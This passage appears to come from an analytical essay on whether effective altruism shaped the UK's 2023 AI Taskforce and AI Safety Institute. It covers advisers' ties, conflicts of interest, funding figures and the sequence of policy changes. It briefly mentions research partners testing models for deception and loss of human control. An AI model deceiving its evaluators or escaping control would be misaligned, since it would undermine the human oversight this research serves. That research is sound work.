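The Citizens could, however, have put more emphasis on the Taskforce's staff and partners. Some of the first researchers came from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, two non-profits that Open Philanthropy had funded and that were also Taskforce partners. Other partners, such as the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, came from outside the effective-altruism movement.

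Byline Times described effective altruism as centring on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Some effective altruists do this, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the idea famous. But it is a poor summary of the movement, and it doesn't fit the Taskforce, where Hogarth worked unpaid and his researchers took pay cuts. A critic needs to show that effective altruists changed which risks the Taskforce studied.

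The investigation also alleged commercial conflicts of interest. Entrepreneur First, the investment company co-founded by the board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had raised money from two founders of DeepMind. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio directs, had received $10 million from Google since 2016. These facts might support a complaint that AI companies had too much influence over the government, but they are not evidence of effective altruism.

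The Taskforce said its appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Byline Times reported that DSIT did not respond when asked what this meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. This left outsiders unable to check for a conflict, though DSIT's silence does not show that there was one.

Parliament looked more closely at Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI companies. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that he had gone through every investment with DSIT's most senior civil servant and agreed to sell those that conflicted with the job. The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. The committee still wanted more openness,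 including a public statement within six months of such an appointment that the agreed steps were complete. Its finding about Hogarth's investments does not address whether anyone involved held effective-altruist views.

### Extreme risks and present harms

The best evidence for the critics' second claim is that the government disbanded two other advisory bodies. In July 2023 it disbanded the AI Council, which had advised ministers on AI and promoted its use in business and society. On 7 September the Taskforce announced its advisory board, and two days later the government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. On 12 September Baroness Harding, a member of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told Hogarth that the Taskforce's board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. AI systems could already discriminate in recruitment, lending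 and policing, and a critic could reasonably say that the government was dismissing people who worried about such harms and hiring people who worried about catastrophe.

Several witnesses told the Lords committee much the same. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said the government had entered "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The committee agreed that ministers were moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It thought extinction-level risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were highly unlikely to within ten.

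But the committee agreed only partly with The Citizens. It wanted more attention to present harms, but also more support for British AI companies, which The Citizens would probably not have welcomed. It also took catastrophes short of extinction seriously, and asked AISI to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how AI might cause one and what the warning signs would be.

The committee's report also contains some of the best available figures on the Taskforce's funding. The £100 million covered 2023–24 and 2024–25, with a budget of £35.5 million for the first year. That left about £64.5 million for the second year, which began only after Sunak's "already invested" speech. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee in December 2023 that most of AISI's spending would go on safety research.

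By comparison, the government's Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition on bias in AI, was worth £400,000. That contrast exaggerates how one-sided the government was, because it was also funding other work. Two days after Sunak's London Tech Week speech, DSIT announced £54 million for research on secure and trustworthy AI, much of which would probably count as AI safety in the broad sense. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the work was still balanced and that only the public rhetoric had changed.

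Hogarth answered that the Taskforce had to start somewhere. In April 2023 he had written in the Financial Times that a race to build "God-like" AI could destroy humanity. Once in the job, he told TIME that the Taskforce would put nearer risks first, such as cyberattacks and the design of dangerous pathogens. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that this was "a sequencing challenge" and that other work would follow. He also cited WannaCry, the 2017 cyberattack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and cost about £90 million, to show that a national security problem could also affect patients.

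This is a good reply to The Citizens, who had accused the government of focusing on "a far-off apocalypse". It is a weaker reply to the charge that the Taskforce followed effective-altruist priorities, because the movement has long treated engineered pandemics as one of the gravest risks. Effective altruists and intelligence agencies would both ask for a programme on AI and biological weapons, so the choice of subject can't show which of them influenced the Taskforce.

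By the end of October, the Taskforce had also begun to work on harms that its critics cared about. It recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on ethics and accountability in machine learning, to help evaluate AI's effects on society. Its summit demonstrations covered societal harm as well as loss of human control. It worked on loss of control with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

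The UK government launched AISI in November to address risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, which it called the most unlikely risk. A DSIT official told the Lords that AISI would bring in professional ethicists. Present harms were therefore part of the official agenda within five months of Hogarth's appointment, but no published figures show how much money went to addressing them.

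In February 2025 the Labour government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) quoted Hogarth as saying that the Institute had focused on security "from the start". That fits what he had told the Lords, but not the launch announcement, and Meyer noted that the Institute had since invited applications for grants on societal risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Meyer that the change could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed.

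Meyer also thought the Institute no longer seemed to be working on loss of control. If so, it returned to the subject in July 2025, when it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. The critics' description therefore fits the Institute better after the change of name than it did in November 2023. But effective altruism is unlikely to be the reason. Meyer linked the change to Britain's wish to stay close to the Trump administration, and Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, defended it on grounds of economic growth and protecting citizens.

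The Institute now describes its tests as covering areas critical to national security and public safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' performance in some of those areas was doubling every eight months. That supports Hogarth's view that these risks were not far off.

### Whether the ties caused the agenda

The dates make it less likely that the Taskforce's advisers caused the shift to AI safety. On 24 May 2023 the government was still describing the £100 million as money for British AI capability, but by 12 June Sunak was calling it funding for AI safety. The Taskforce did not announce Christiano's and Krueger's roles until September. Either could have advised officials informally before then, but no evidence of this has come to light.

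The Taskforce's agenda is at least as likely to have produced its ties to effective altruism as to have resulted from them. A government that wanted to study catastrophic risk from AI in 2023 had to recruit from a small field, and Open Philanthropy had funded much of it. Müller and Spielkamp put the funder's grants for AI safety research at $336 million, more than twice the Taskforce's budget, though spread over several years. Hogarth's public appeal for researchers circulated on an effective altruism forum within days of his appointment. It would have been difficult to hire from the field without taking on anyone with ties to the movement.

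Effective altruists wrote about the funding as though they had no part in arranging it. In April a contributor to the same forum thought the government's main aim was economic growth and that the money was more likely to make AI more capable than to make it safer. Someone replied that the government seemed to have "no appreciation for the catastrophic risk potential" of AI.

The mood had changed by June, when *UK PM*, a post on LessWrong (a forum popular with people worried about AI), welcomed Sunak's promise that the Taskforce would be about safety. It urged readers to quote the Prime Minister and write newspaper articles praising the spending, so that the phrase "$125M for AI safety research" would be "locked in". It also suggested urging other countries to follow.

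This is evidence that supporters wanted to influence how people described the money, which gave them a reason to repeat Sunak's ranking whether or not anyone had checked it. But the post was a reaction to something Sunak had already said, and its writer evidently feared that he might not stick to it, which suggests that the writer did not control the policy. Better-connected members of the movement may have known more, and two forum posts cannot represent them all.

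Warnings from the people building AI most likely caused the change in June. Sunak met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 May to discuss the technology's risks, as Punching Up's *The AI White Paper explained* (2023) reported that week. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had briefed him in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence. At the end of May, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit about a week later, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Sanchez-Graells's *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) said such warnings seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action.

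Even on this explanation, effective altruism may have influenced Sunak indirectly, by helping to pay for the warning he heard. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. But many signatories had their own standing in the field, and a critic would have to show that they would have kept quiet without the movement's money. The executives also had commercial reasons to talk about future dangers, as The Citizens argued, and that would be influence by the AI industry rather than by the movement.

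National security interest is a good explanation for what the Taskforce did next. National security officials held three of the seven seats on its first advisory board, and Hogarth told the Lords that people were giving briefings on "potentially quite consequential increases in risks". Another witness, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, wondered why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence.

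British politicians had also discussed extreme risks before 2023, though not very seriously. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes Boris Johnson asking the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". The government's 2021 AI strategy ended with a section proposing work on catastrophic risks, but its main concerns were bias, transparency and jobs. A House of Lords committee had dismissed superintelligent machines in 2018, but suggested that Britain host a global summit on AI ethics. Ritchie and his co-authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, but the speeches and documents they cite are public. This history helps to explain why Sunak's officials were receptive to the warnings, but not why the government changed its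 emphasis in a particular three weeks.

Sunak had political reasons as well. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, suggested that Sunak, with perhaps a year left in office, might have seen leading the world's response to AI as his best chance of a legacy. Gill also thought Sunak should be "taken at his word" that the subject mattered, since a summit was unlikely to win many votes. Records of who advised the Prime Minister between 24 May and 12 June would be the best test of these explanations, including the one about effective altruism.
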